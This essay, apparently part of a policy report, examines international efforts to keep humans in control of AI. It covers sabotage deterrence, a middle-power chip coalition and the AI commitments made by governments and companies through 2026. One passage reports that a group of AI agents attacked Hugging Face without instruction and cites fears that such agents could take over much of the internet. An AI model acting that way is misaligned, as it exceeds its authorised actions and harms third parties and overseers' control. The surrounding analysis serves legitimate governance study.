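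The target may also be hard to hit. The largest data centres are easy to find, but a state could spread training over many small sites or hide copies of a finished model. An attack might delay the next model but leave the current one running elsewhere.

An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would also be an attack on a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues already worry that China might start a preventive war if the United States were about to reach superintelligence, and MAIM relies on the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace.

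Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to lower these risks. States could say in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. The draft treaty sets a clearer threshold, because inspectors can measure the size of a training run. Supporters of MAIM can also reply that a project big enough to threaten the world would need more chips and researchers than a state could easily hide, and that sabotage need not kill anyone.

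A state that secretly sabotages a training run is less likely to start a war, but the victim may blame the failure on bad luck and try again. The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. If the saboteur claims responsibility, the victim gets a clearer warning but also a clearer reason to retaliate.

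MAIM might slow the development race between great powers, though it looks too accident-prone to rely on for decades. It could do little about a handover of control to AI, which may never involve a single project that alarms anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to adopt AI weapons and carefully build AI into military command, which could add to the competitive pressure. They acknowledge that keeping meaningful human control over such systems remains a hard problem.

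Sabotage could deter a handover in one way. A state that lets AI run its army has more to lose if a rival can make the AI fail, so generals who feared a cyberattack in the first hour of a war might insist on keeping officers who could take over from it.

### A coalition without the superpowers

If the United States and China are the likeliest offenders, other countries may not want to wait for them to lead. In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed that middle powers start on their own. Members would agree not to build superintelligence and would restrict trade with countries that pursued it. As more countries joined, the pressure on the rest would grow, until even a superpower might find it better to join.

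Middle powers have little AI computing power. Germany, Japan and France used to lead in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they played only marginal roles in AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, China 15% and all other countries except the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with nearly 70%.

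Middle powers have large markets and control chokepoints in the AI supply chain. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have an economy at least as large as America's. With Taiwan, they could stop the supply of new AI chips to both superpowers.

They could also afford to compensate the members that lost business. ASML sold about €33 billion in machines and services in 2025, about 0.1% of those economies' combined output. It would be harder to replace American troops in South Korea, American help for Taiwan, or the American parts in ASML's machines, all of which Washington could withhold.

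The tax dispute of 2025 is a discouraging precedent for a coalition. Many of the same countries opposed the United States then, and they gave way when Congress threatened to tax their companies. They might hold out longer over superintelligence if they thought their survival was at stake. They probably wouldn't over a handover of control to AI in the United States, because it would hurt them gradually and give them cheaper goods in the meantime.

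A middle-power coalition could still be useful before then. Its members could promise one another not to hand control to AI, which would remove some of the competitive pressure among them. They could also develop inspections that the superpowers might later adopt. But Barnett points out that an agreement gets harder to reach as more countries become important in AI and fewer follow Washington or Beijing. Middle powers that built their own AI industries to gain influence could make that problem worse.

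### How long the leverage would last

A coalition's leverage over China in advanced chips should last for several years. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Even so, the computing power available to China could grow. If Nvidia's output kept rising 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 880,000 that Huawei will make in 2026. China would be falling further behind in the race to develop AI. But to hand control to AI, it would need only enough chips to run its ministries and its army, which is far fewer than it would need to keep up in that race.

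Using the leverage also weakens it. In November 2026, Trump said that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". A state that expects an embargo will stockpile, as Huawei did with memory chips, and once the embargo starts, its own manufacturers have a captive market.

If sanctions cut an offender's output by 5.5% but a handover raised its annual growth by half a percentage point, the offender would need about eleven years to make up the loss if it never found substitutes. If substitutes shrank the loss by a fifth each year, the gain would overtake it in the fifth year, leaving the coalition less than half as long to make the offender comply.

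Renting out computing power would preserve more leverage than selling chips, because the owner can cut off a customer in minutes. Barnett recommends that small buyers rent computing power in a few large data centres instead of buying chips, mainly so that governments can keep track of the hardware. If those data centres were abroad, a small country that automated its government on rented machines could not keep using them during an embargo.

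But most of the companies renting out computing power would be American. Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would bring even more of the world's computing power under Washington's control. If the Dutch tax office relied on an AI system in Virginia, the United States could threaten to switch that system off as soon as the Netherlands talked of withholding lithography machines.

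## The conduct of governments and companies up to December 2026

Chips, minerals and markets give a coalition leverage, but its members must first agree on what to use that leverage against. By December 2026 governments and AI companies had made several commitments about AI safety or human control of AI, but none set a penalty for violations.

| Commitment | What it obliges | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
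|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese nuclear statement, November 2024 | Keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody | Nothing stated |
| US and Chinese incident channel, September 2026 | Warn each other of serious AI incidents | Nobody, since each side decides what to report | Nothing stated |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies monitor and audit their own models | Company boards and outside auditors | Nothing stated |
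| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Outside testers, in some cases | Signers set no common limit to break |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Involve a person in major military operations | Nobody | Nothing stated |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | Develop an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 | The 128 member states | No rule exists yet |

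The nuclear statement, the Shenzhen understanding and the Geneva mandate deal with handing decisions to AI, but only decisions about weapons. The other three deal with the safety of AI systems. A government could therefore honour all six and still let AI run its courts and tax office.

### Who decides to use a nuclear weapon

President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, but China had not.

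The rule is clear because it covers a single decision. But both governments probably gave up very little by accepting it. American policy already required a person to make that decision, and few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

The statement also leaves open how much AI may do before the decision. A missile fired from the other side of the world arrives in about half an hour. The statement would allow an AI system to detect the launch, judge it to be real and recommend a response, leaving the president five minutes to approve it. The visa official's eight-second approvals similarly satisfied a rule that a person must decide.

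### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Most states want limits on such weapons, but their UN votes on the subject are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States voted yes that year but no in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an international agreement, according to the Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

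Binding rules on autonomous weapons could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

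Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia also raised procedural objections that led to several formal meetings being cancelled. Ukraine, whose army depends heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

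After talking through the night, the members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. In practice a few governments object every time, including some of those with the most advanced weapons.

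InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials therefore suggest negotiating outside the UN framework. States did this after the same convention produced only weak rules on landmines. Canada and others negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which 122 states signed in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban held up well for more than two decades, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they might need mines against a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers would expose its members to the same pressure, probably sooner, because those weapons are improving much faster than mines.

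### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two governments also chartered boards to manage trade and investment.

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American announcement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms the agreement from the Chinese side. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

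The channel could be valuable in a crisis. The players in RAND's cyberattack exercise, for example, could have used a quick and believable message from Beijing about who or what was to blame. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government that has lost control of an AI system may also prefer to keep quiet about it. The channel would also fail if nobody answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

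The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced the commitment closest to a limit on handing over control. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on television the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

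The first of those rules would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, but the second might not. An army could let 1,000 drones each choose one target and argue that none of the attacks was major. The Chinese account was even vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

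Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that, on the day he met Xi, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. While Bessent was praising the agreement on human involvement, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a binding treaty on weapons that work without it. These positions are compatible if Washington objects only to being legally bound. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war already apply to such weapons. But a government can more easily drop a promise that it will not make legally binding.

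China presents itself as the supporter of global rules. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* describes how Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025, possibly to be based in Shanghai. It is hard to tell how much China would accept from such a body, because American opposition means that China has not had to decide. The Chinese government is also eager to automate, and has said that AI should permeate 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030, according to WVIA. It can pursue that target while still claiming that humans are in control.

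Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit of large economies near Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump had said Xi would attend. The summit's main themes were deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). By 5 December neither government had published a way to check the Shenzhen understanding.

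### Companies that ask to be slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

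He proposed three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take it too, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

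Evaluators inside a company could see whether it follows its own rules, so this is a more serious check than anything the American and Chinese governments have offered each other. But the companies volunteered for it, and nothing obliges them to continue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it.

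The third step conflicts with another of Amodei's aims. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", partly through limits on chip exports, and thought a global agreement on pace "unlikely". Seeking a large lead makes sense in the 2013 race model, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But China has little reason to cooperate, because it would be agreeing to stay behind. Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

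In November Amodei followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes American legislation. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wanted speed limits that would prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. Of the proposals governments and companies were discussing in late 2026, this came closest to limiting a handover outside the armed forces, because it would keep people involved in AI research. It was only an outline and would bind only companies under American law.

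The White House Accord is less demanding. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee ensure that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out.

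AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* dismisses the accord because all six companies already did these things, and suggests that they hoped to write future rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Companies had more to fear from existing law than from the accord. *Incumbent Advantage* also reports that the day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, in which it planned to compel executives to testify.

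The accord has since become more specific. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in early December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. Outsiders can at least see whether a company misses a deadline.

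### Coalitions without the leaders

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

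A small group can be a sensible start, because its members could work out how to report incidents or test models, and others could adopt the methods later. But the two governments most likely to lead a race to hand control to AI have not signed the Paris Call, and its signers made no commitments about trade with them. Nordhaus's proposed climate club would tax outsiders' exports to give them a reason to join. The Paris Call has no similar incentive, and a country that joins takes on duties that its rivals avoid.

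Two weeks later Guterres asked for much more. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The Geneva conference had ended two days earlier, after more than a decade of talks, with an agreement to spend another two years on weapons alone. His deadline therefore looks very optimistic, especially as Trump had just rejected any global rules.

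*The limits of a coalition of democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, also favours the UN. It proposes a General Assembly process on verification, with a prominent role for the countries most exposed to the risks, and a body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. This would be fairer to countries that do not build advanced AI, but it would still need the consent of the two countries that build most of it.

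### What the public wants

Many Americans would welcome slower AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

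Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. Leaders of countries where people are more excited may face less pressure at home to sign a treaty, and voters might even blame them for the economic growth lost by signing one.

There is more agreement across borders on weapons. In a 28-country Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, an average of 61% of people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities opposed it in the United States (55%), China (53%) and Russia (58%). This suggests a treaty on such weapons would be popular even in countries whose governments have resisted one, although the survey is old and came before the heavy use of drones in Ukraine.

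These polls measure what people think, but not how much they would give up for it. Someone may want AI to develop more slowly and still object if a trade war with China raises the price of a phone. The voters who sustained Britain's campaign against the slave trade cared enough to make sacrifices for it. A majority that ranks AI below jobs and prices would give a president much less reason to maintain an embargo.

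### First steps, or promises that cost nothing?

Weak agreements have sometimes led to strong ones. In 1985 states signed a convention on the ozone layer that mainly obliged them to cooperate on research, and two years later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and, with Britain, signed a ban on most kinds of nuclear test that August. The incident channel and the Geneva mandate may be similar early steps, in which case it is unfair to criticize them for lacking penalties.

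Other declarations failed. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war but had no means of enforcement, and Japan invaded Manchuria three years later. The successes also followed alarming events. The hotline came after the Cuban missile crisis, and scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 caused less alarm, and they influenced the companies more than they influenced Trump. A worse incident might well lead to rules on dangerous AI systems, but a gradual handover of control may never cause a single event that frightens everyone.

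A signature is also weak evidence of a government's intentions if the government would sign regardless of them. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a government sincerely wants to keep people in charge. If 90% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would sign a declaration that includes no checks, a signature should raise your estimate only to 53%. If 60% of sincere governments but only 10% of insincere ones would admit inspectors, an agreement to inspections should raise it to 86%.

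By this test the companies have done somewhat more than the governments. Anthropic has let outside evaluators in, and the signers of the accord have set dates they could miss. Washington and Beijing have signed only what an insincere government would also sign, so the second reading fits their conduct better so far. They have a fairly easy way to show otherwise in Geneva. If both governments really intend to keep a person involved in every major military operation, they could support a binding rule to that effect by 2028, since it would forbid nothing they plan to do.
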